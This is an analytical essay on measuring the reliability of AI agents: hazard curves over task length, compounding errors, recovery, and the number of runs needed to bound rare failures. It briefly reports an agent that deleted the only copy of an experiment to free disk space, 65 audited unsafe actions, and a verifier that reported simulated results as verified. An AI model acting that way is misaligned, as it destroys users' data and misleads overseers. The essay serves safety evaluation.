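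Difficulty for agents also rises unevenly along the horizontal axis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A bend in a success curve may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

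### What single runs leave open and repeated runs add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can establish little about how the hazard changes within a task. The model assumes that each task has a fixed difficulty, called its frailty, which multiplies the hazard throughout, that all tasks share one shape k, and that difficulty does not depend on length. A log-logistic curve of steepness β is then compatible with any k of at least β. A Weibull fit likewise gives only a lower limit on k, so if the fitted shape is 0.6, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53.

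If a model's 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, then β is at most 1 and the curve does not rule out a constant hazard. METR's published horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, put it almost exactly on the boundary.

Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. Write H(t) for the hazard that a task of length t and difficulty 1 accumulates from start to finish. A task of difficulty Z then has a success probability of exp(−Z × H(t)). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

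exp(−Z × H(t))² = exp(−2 × Z × H(t))

Two runs of a task are therefore as likely to both succeed as one run is to survive twice the accumulated hazard. If the hazard is constant, a task twice as long accumulates twice the hazard, so the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks on which one run succeeds. In general, the matching task is longer by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 3.2 for k = 0.6 and 1.4 for k = 2. The equation holds for each task separately, so it also holds for the average over tasks of different difficulty.

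In Zhao's model, requiring four successes in a row shortens the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), where k is the shape parameter. A constant hazard (k = 1) would give a factor of 4, and a falling hazard would give a larger one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes in a row was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. In the model, these figures imply a k of about 1.6, so the hazard would rise.

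Zhao's reanalysis found no evidence of a falling hazard under any of its main specifications. In METR's older data set, the estimates for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This precaution matters because runs launched together may share a server fault, which would make their outcomes agree just as a rising hazard does. In the newer data set, this comparison was possible for five leading models, and the estimates for three of them also pointed to a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals for all ten leading models in the newer data included a constant hazard.

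### The prefix assumption

Even repeated runs show only whether the agent completed each task. Interpreting the results as a hazard within a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length.

Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 50 percent of two-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 20 percent of runs on the two-hour tasks fail in the first hour, and 37.5 percent of the remaining runs fail in the second, so the hazard rises. But the hazard could also be constant, if two-hour tasks are harder from the outset and runs have a 29 percent chance of failing in each hour, which also gives 50 percent overall. Zhao proves that if results recorded at the end of tasks are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can determine from those results whether the assumption is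 true. Such results can refute the assumption only in special cases, for instance if an agent does better on longer tasks.

A direct test needs the same task in two lengths and a record of whether the agent was still correct at a fixed point. In Zhao's four experiments, a model received a starting digit and two lists of coefficients. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. The short version was the first half of the long one. Each experiment used 100 new instances and ran each instance eight times at each length.

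| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication at temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication with recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

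In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs got the first 24 steps right, but only 573 of 800 long runs did, even though those steps were identical. The prefix assumption, that the same opening steps fail equally often in short and long runs, therefore failed on this task. In the replication with the recommended settings, the extra failures in long runs came mainly at the end of the shared steps. The failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

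On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect, although they added only 144 tokens, and the request for more answers contributed little. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect, and the request for more answers also clearly contributed. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate fell back to about that of a short task.

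The hazard also rose within long runs. If it were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was below that square by an average of 50 percentage points. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption. It shows that the hazard accumulated faster in the second half for at least some instances, though not necessarily for most.

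The experiments used two open models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools or environment. It is unknown whether longer agent tasks are also harder from the beginning, but they often come with longer instructions and more files. If they are harder from the beginning, a tester who uses shorter instructions and stops runs after 50 steps may find fewer failures than would occur in the first 50 steps of a longer task.

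### Are longer tasks riskier because errors are correlated?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured success on much more realistic work. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the standard harness, mean success fell as the estimated human time rose:

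| Human time | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The researchers compared this with the decline that a constant risk at each step would produce. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of the short tasks. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes need four times as many steps, it should complete 0.758^4, or 33 percent, of them, but it completed 22 percent. If tasks of 5 to 30 minutes need twice as many steps as the short ones, Mistral Nemo should complete 29 percent of them, but it completed 12 percent. Khanal and colleagues concluded that success declines faster than geometrically. They attributed this to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

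Not every model shows this faster decline. With the same factor of four for all ten models, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air fall below the prediction for 30-to-120-minute tasks, and GLM-4.5 Air by just two points, well within its margin of error. With a factor of two for the 5-to-30-minute tasks, six models fall below the prediction, some only slightly. The result also depends on the assumed number of steps. If the longer tasks needed six times as many steps as the short ones, the prediction for Qwen3 30B would be 19 percent, below its actual 22 percent. The true factor varies by field, since a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25.

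Correlated errors would not explain a faster decline anyway. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps go right in 81 percent of runs. If they always occur together, both go right in 90 percent. In general, for two steps with error rate ε,

P(both right) = (1 − ε)² + covariance of the errors

so positive correlation makes a flawless run more likely, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. The same holds over many steps if errors cluster because some runs are worse than others throughout. An appendix to the paper derives an upper limit on the chance of a flawless run that shrinks as correlation grows, which has the effect the wrong way round. Persistence in a mistake doesn't help the argument either, because the geometric prediction already treats every error as fatal. An early mistake could speed up the decline if it raised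 the average error rate at later steps, but that is a rising hazard, and correlation alone does not imply one.

A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks are harder at each step. Adding login tokens to a web application, one of the long tasks, is a different kind of work from correcting an off-by-one error. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1 percent on the shortest tasks to 25 percent on the longest. This fits better with long tasks being harder from the beginning than with correlated errors, the explanation Khanal and colleagues give. Llama 3.3 70B completed 37 percent of the tasks lasting 30 to 120 minutes and 55 percent of the longer ones, which could not happen if the shorter tasks were the opening parts of the longer ones. The study therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

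### Following every run for the same number of steps

The survival analysis by Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this problem because every run had the same 20-step limit. The agent took the smaller reward early in about one run in six, and in 6.2 percent of all runs it did so at the first step. Over the remaining 19 steps, the average risk per step among runs where it had not yet done so was between 0.6 and 0.7 percent, about a tenth of the risk at the first step.

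Part of that drop may again come from mixing runs with different risks. The researchers told some agents to play a child, an adult or an elderly person, and varied how much the agent was supposed to crave the reward. The odds of taking it at a given step were 8.65 times higher for a "child" and 5.6 times higher for an "elderly person" than for an "adult". Runs with the most tempted characters therefore dropped out first. When the researchers removed the characters, the early spike largely disappeared.

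The pattern also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's risk was concentrated in the first two or three steps. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard peaked early and rose again from about step 14. A Weibull curve cannot describe this last pattern, because its hazard can only rise, only fall or stay constant. A mixture of runs with constant hazards cannot produce the late rise either, because the riskiest runs tend to fail first, which lowers the average hazard among those that remain. The hazard must therefore have increased in at least some runs.

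The agents knew which step they had reached and when the waiting would end, and that knowledge, rather than accumulated mistakes, could explain the increase. The regression also assumes that a given character multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. A tester can avoid that assumption by using the same records to draw separate hazard curves for each model and character.

### Failing a task and doing harm

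In the data from METR and from Khanal and colleagues, a run fails if the agent does not complete its task. In Bogdanov and colleagues' game, failure means taking a smaller reward. Neither kind of failure resembles deleting a customer database, and the hazard of a harmful action may behave quite differently. Ord expected risk to grow with working time because an agent has to get every necessary subtask right to complete a long task. A harmful action, however, needs only one step at which the agent has both the access and a reason to misuse it.

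Failing the task early can keep an agent from doing harm later. An agent that gets stuck at step 10 never reaches step 40, where it might have run a harmful delete command. A more capable agent reaches step 40 more often, so its risk of doing harm in a run can rise while its risk of failing the task falls. Survival analysts call task failure and harm competing risks. To estimate the hazard at step 40, meaning the chance of harm at that step for a run that gets that far, a tester has to count only the runs that were still going at that point.

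Repeated runs are also much less informative about rare harm. Suppose an agent does harm in one run in ten thousand, and all the risk comes from one task in a thousand, where it does harm 10 percent of the time. If a tester runs every task six times, it takes about 8,750 tasks, or 52,500 runs, to expect one task with at least two harmful runs. If the same overall risk were spread evenly over all tasks, it would take almost 7 million tasks. Finding one such task would be strong evidence that a few tasks account for most of the risk, but a test of a few hundred tasks will almost certainly contain none.

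## How do earlier events in a run make later failures possible?

By the middle of a run, an agent is working with whatever its earlier steps left behind, such as open connections, edited files and its own previous answers. A failure is path-dependent if its probability depends on those earlier events. The dependence can take three forms:

- A failure can need an earlier event. The database agent can delete customers' records only once it has connected to the live database, so its hazard is zero until then.
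- An error can raise the chance of further errors. If the agent wrongly notes that it is working on the test copy, it may misread later results to fit.
- An error can be recoverable. An agent that has connected to the wrong database does no harm if it checks the address before deleting anything.

### Two rare events in sequence

Suppose that at each step the agent has a probability of 0.001 of connecting to the live database and leaving the connection open. From the next step on, it has a probability of 0.001 per step of running a destructive command there. A run avoids failure if the agent never connects, or if it connects but never runs the command. With p = 0.001 for both events, the probability of a failure within T steps is

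P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^T − T × p × (1 − p)^(T − 1)

The last term covers runs in which the agent connects but does not run the command. It can connect at any of the T steps, and at each of the other T − 1 steps it avoids an event of probability p. The probability of failure is 1 − 0.8186 − 0.1639, or about 1.75 percent, for 200 steps and about 0.02 percent for 20 steps. The table compares this with a memoryless risk that is equally likely to cause a failure within 20 steps.

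| Steps in the run | Failure needs two events | Memoryless risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 100 | 0.46% | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.75% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 0.93% |

Ten runs of 20 steps use as many steps as one run of 200, but they are about nine times less likely to expose the failure, because every new run starts with the connection closed. The chance that any of the ten fails is 0.19 percent. If the risk were memoryless, the ten short runs would be just as likely to expose the failure as the long one. With 20,000 steps, a tester can expect 1.75 failures from 100 runs of 200 steps, but 0.19 from 1,000 runs of 20 steps.

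As long as T × p is small, the risk of a two-event failure is about (T × p)²/2, so it grows with the square of the run's length. If a failure needs three such events in order, a run ten times as long is about a thousand times as likely to fail. In the two-event example, the average hazard rises from one in a million at step 2 to 166 in a million at step 200. It rises because the share of surviving runs with an open connection grows from 0.1 to 17 percent, even though an agent with an open connection is no more likely to fail at step 200 than at step 2. A Weibull curve fitted to such runs would show the rising hazard but not which event caused it.

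*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure that depended on an earlier event. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. The paper's audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going. If every test run stops before the disk fills up, testers will never see this failure, no matter how many runs they do.

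### Errors in the context lead to more errors

To find out whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes, researchers have to vary the earlier mistakes and keep the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

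The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

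Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, though their training with reinforcement learning may also have helped. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their later accuracy.

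When asked to check their earlier totals, Gemma 3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task does not depend on older ones.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody varied the earlier errors in those runs. The researchers present their results as observations about the models of 2025, not as a permanent property of the technology.

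### A wrong value that persists

An early error can also spoil everything after it, even if the model stays just as accurate at each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, keep a ledger of up to 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token, and flag any code it had seen before.

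At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. It kept adding one correctly, so these later steps would be correct by the measure Sinha and colleagues used. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, after a median of one step.

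The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when left undisturbed. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count failed in all 20 runs. A task-relevant list of the codes already seen also made the count fail in all 20. A tester who adds notes or reminders to a run may therefore change which failures occur.

The model became less reliable at recognising repeated codes even without interference. The hazard rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The extra errors came from codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats, which happened once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A 100-step test could not detect that the model forgets codes after 150 steps, because no code in it could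 be that old.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well 15 models performed when a user explained a task gradually. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving word problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 39 percent lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the model received all the pieces in a single message, it kept 95.1 percent of its original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

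The researchers simulated ten conversations for each instruction. The 90th-percentile score, their measure of what a model can do at its best, fell by 16 percent. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew by 112 percent, so the result depended much more on how each conversation went. Models tended to guess at missing details and propose a complete answer too early, then rely on that answer when new information arrived.

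The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated much like the others in these conversations, where the model did not have all the information it needed at every turn. They also gave longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning had removed self-conditioning in the running-total task, but there the model always had the information it needed.

One variant helps isolate the effect of the earlier conversation. In it, the user ended by repeating all the pieces in one message, which gave the model another attempt. GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange therefore lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the model had all the information by then.

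Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop in multi-turn performance comes from a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, not from a lack of ability. The two explanations differ on why the first misreading occurs, but under both, it affects later turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models show the drop. They also trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance, so the size of the drop in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

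### Why recovery matters so much in long runs

Wang and colleagues describe recovery with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run is still going but contains an uncorrected error. At each step,

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r;
- a contaminated run fails with probability b.

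With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, 11 percent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with 64 percent if it recovers with probability 0.25 per step.

A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the probability that it fails first is

b / (r + b)

Every error eventually ends in failure when r = 0, but only one in six does when r = 0.25. This increase in r raises the average number of steps before a run fails, (q + r + b) / (q × b), from 53 to 220. At this error rate, a 100-step run has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error, so its survival depends mostly on what happens after errors.

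The probabilities are illustrative, not measured. Preventing errors would also help, since halving q without any recovery would raise survival at 100 steps from 11 to 31 percent.

Recovery also determines how much testers can learn about long runs from short ones. With r = 0.25, the average hazard is about 0.45 percent after ten steps and hardly rises after that. Without recovery, it is 1.1 percent after ten steps and 2.5 percent after fifty. If an agent recovers quickly, its hazard soon becomes almost constant, so a tester can extrapolate from fairly short runs.

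*SWE-agent* (2024) measured how often a coding agent based on GPT-4 Turbo recovered from failed edits. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2 percent chance after one failed edit. About half of the 2,294 runs contained a failed edit. A language model sorted 248 failed runs by cause and attributed 23.4 percent of them to cascades of failed edits.

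The drop to 57.2 percent doesn't prove that a failed edit makes the next one harder, because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place. A change to the harness gives better evidence. The agent solved 18 percent of tasks with a check that rejected edits containing major errors such as broken syntax, and 15 percent without it.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter in newer agents too. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved 72 percent of their tasks. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19 percent of their tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback such as failing tests, which software projects provide more often. The tasks also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the feedback contributed.

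### Where errors enter a run

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find where each went wrong. They used Claude, a language model, to annotate the runs, and they report no figure for agreement between human annotators. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

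The researchers checked the annotations against steps that people had marked as decisive. The two were within one step in 59 percent of the 88 runs. The early median partly reflects the method, because the instructions were to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. A mistake also looks earlier as a share of the run when the agent keeps going for a long time afterward.

In these runs, no response to a detected problem fully removed the error. This is weak evidence about how often agents recover, because a collection of failures would usually exclude runs in which the agent fully corrected its mistake. The runs also didn't change any shared or outside systems, so they are evidence about failed tasks but not about harmful actions.

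*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents in a terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and settled the labels. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. A test that stopped after ten steps would end many of these runs after the decisive error but before any visible sign of it.

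Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 coding, terminal and science runs. After its first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent it never noticed the mistake. They also compared steps that followed a correct step with steps that followed a wrong one:

| Type of run | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
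|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These rates imply that a streak of wrong steps lasts about 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in the terminal. Agents soon return to correct steps, but this often doesn't repair the damage. In 84.1 percent of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when taken by itself. A judge that looks only at the end of a run could miss these failures.

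In about 43 percent of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Wang et al. and Zhao et al. assigned a starting point to every failed run, so their medians may make failure look more like a single event than it is.

### Does the first error cause the later ones?

Hard tasks produce both early and late errors, so the two can be correlated even if early errors don't cause late ones. Suppose one run in twenty is on a task so hard that the agent gets half of its steps wrong, while in the other runs it gets 1 percent wrong. Suppose also that, within a run, a mistake has no effect on later steps. Across all runs, the next step is then wrong 36.5 percent of the time after a wrong step and 2.3 percent of the time after a correct one. Task difficulty alone produces this 16-fold difference, which is larger than either difference in the table from Rahman and colleagues.

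Systems that predict failures face the same problem. Researchers usually score them by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these rates scores 0.9 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task, because it gives every run of a task the same risk.

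In their data, more than 99.93 percent of the comparisons behind such scores were between runs on different tasks or by different models. A predictor given only the difficulty of each task for each model scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task, monitors given only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. If early errors often decide the outcome, these monitors mostly failed to detect them. The errors may not have been visible yet, or the successful runs may have contained similar errors that the agent later corrected.

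Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In a benchmark where 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, 515 combinations of model and task had both successes and failures. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. After a call to a tool outside this list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. The calculation compared calls within the same run, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the result.

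But a run can also contain both easy and hard stretches, and some side tasks need the same unusual tool several times in a row, so a series of such calls does not prove that each caused the next. Lee found no statistically significant difference in tool choice between the first halves of successful and failed runs, and concluded that agents drift away gradually instead of making one decisive early mistake. However, the measure compares only tool names. It would miss the database agent's decisive error, because the agent would use the same tool to connect to either database.

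The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Serval avoid these problems because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The experiments show that earlier errors can cause later ones, but only in simple bookkeeping tasks. Lee proposes a similar test for realistic work. Researchers would copy a run at the point where it begins to drift, steer one copy back towards the usual tools and let the other continue unchanged. Both copies would have the same task and history up to that point, so the difference in success rates over many pairs would measure the effect of the correction. The test requires a way to replay a run from a changed step.

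## How many runs does it take to find a failure or show that it is rare?

The simplest way to test an agent is to run it many times from the start and count the failures, which is called naive Monte Carlo. If each run fails independently with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this chance is only about 63 percent after 1/p runs and reaches about 95 percent after 3/p.

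The same formula gives an upper bound on p when n runs produce no failure. Setting the probability of that result, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 gives a 95 percent confidence bound of p ≈ 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a thousand runs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in at most about three runs per thousand.

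Estimating p takes more runs than bounding it. Dividing the standard error √(p × (1 − p) / n) by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures seen, which is np on average. A relative error of 10 percent takes about a hundred failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. That would produce about ten events and a relative error of 32 percent.

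For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, at 100,000 tokens per run, the budgets are:

| Aim | Runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expect one failure | 1 million | 100 billion |
| Show that p is at most one in a million, if no run fails | 3 million | 300 billion |
| Estimate p with a relative error of 10 percent | 100 million | 10 trillion |

At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, 300 billion tokens cost $300,000. If each run takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the agent running in parallel would take three weeks. A large developer could afford this for one agent and one kind of failure, but probably couldn't repeat it after every update.

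Even a good agent may not pass a test that requires three million runs without a failure. One that fails once in a million runs on average has only a 5 percent chance of passing. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58 million runs. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs from 3/n to 4.7/n, so a tester who wants to allow for one should plan 4.7 million runs from the start, because extending the test only after a bad result would let too many unsafe agents pass.

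### When short runs can replace long ones

If the chance of failure is the same at every step, regardless of what happened earlier in the run, the rule of three applies to steps as well as runs. After n clean runs of T steps each, the chance of failure per step is at most 3/(nT) with 95 percent confidence. Three million clean steps therefore limit it to one in a million, whatever the length of the runs. Short runs may take less compute for the same number of steps because the model has less context to process at each one.

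However, they don't reduce the number of steps needed. To show that a 1,000-step run fails at most once in a million times, the tester has to bound the hazard at one in a billion per step. That takes three billion steps without a failure, as many as in three million full-length runs.

Short runs cannot replace long ones if the hazard keeps rising, as it does when a failure needs two events in sequence. If the hazard levels off after ten steps, a 50-step run provides 40 steps at that level, but testers still need some long runs to check that it has levelled off.

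### Why repeating one scenario is not enough

Suppose again that one request in a thousand mentions both databases, and that the agent deletes live data in one in a thousand of those runs and never in any others. A tester who can afford a million runs could spend them in several ways:

| Different requests | Runs of each | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 47% |
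| 100 | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

With a hundred requests, the test will probably not include one that mentions both databases, and repeating the others can't make up for that. If a tester runs m randomly chosen scenarios r times each, and scenario i has failure probability p(i), the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

(1/m) × [variance of p(i) between scenarios + average of p(i) × (1 − p(i)) / r]

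Repeating each scenario more times shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The rule of three also applies to the number of scenarios, so if 300 randomly chosen scenarios all prove safe, up to 1 percent of all scenarios could still be dangerous, however often the tester ran each one. Repeats are more useful for measuring the risk in a scenario that already looks suspicious.

### What testing alone can show about aircraft and cars

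Engineers reached the limits of this approach with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

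Their calculation treats the software as a black box and assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. They noted that testing would be even harder if this probability changed during a flight, because the tester would have to put the system into a random state for each moment of the flight and test it from there.

They made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is the same 1.14 million years. If it handles one input a month and the tests are equally fast, the expected test time is 16 days. Agents partly fit this exception. Testers can run thousands of copies at once and skip the hours an agent would spend waiting for people, although the model still needs time to generate its tokens. A target of one in a million per run is also a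 thousand times less strict than one in a billion per flight.

Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how much reliability improves as engineers fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

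Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a system has worked perfectly for a time t₀. They assumed a constant failure rate, tests that resemble real use, and an observer with no prior knowledge of the rate. The probability that the system works for a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

At t = t₀ this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Likewise, an agent that has completed three million runs without a failure and is then used for a million runs a day has an even chance of failing within three days. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, whereas Littlewood and Strigini average over all possible rates, so the two results are consistent.

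They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that another long period of failure-free operation seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. A developer who retrains a model after finding a failure has the same problem, because failure-free runs of the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.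 The same comparison for injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. These calculations assume that the risk per mile is constant and that the software does not change during the test.

### Can prior evidence replace test runs?

An obvious reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this with two numbers, a and b, that describe the observer's prior belief. The probability of a further failure-free time t becomes

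[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

When a = 1, the prior parameter b has the same effect as b hours of earlier failure-free operation. To claim an even chance of another million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000, an observer must start with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours. The test then supplies only a thousandth of the evidence, so the claim depends almost entirely on whether the prior belief is justified.

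One possible justification is the developer's record. If all n products built with the same method were reliable enough, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short. The new product must also resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

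Another approach is to run several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then check each version separately with a feasible number of tests. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An agent and a second model that monitors it could also tend to fail on the same inputs.

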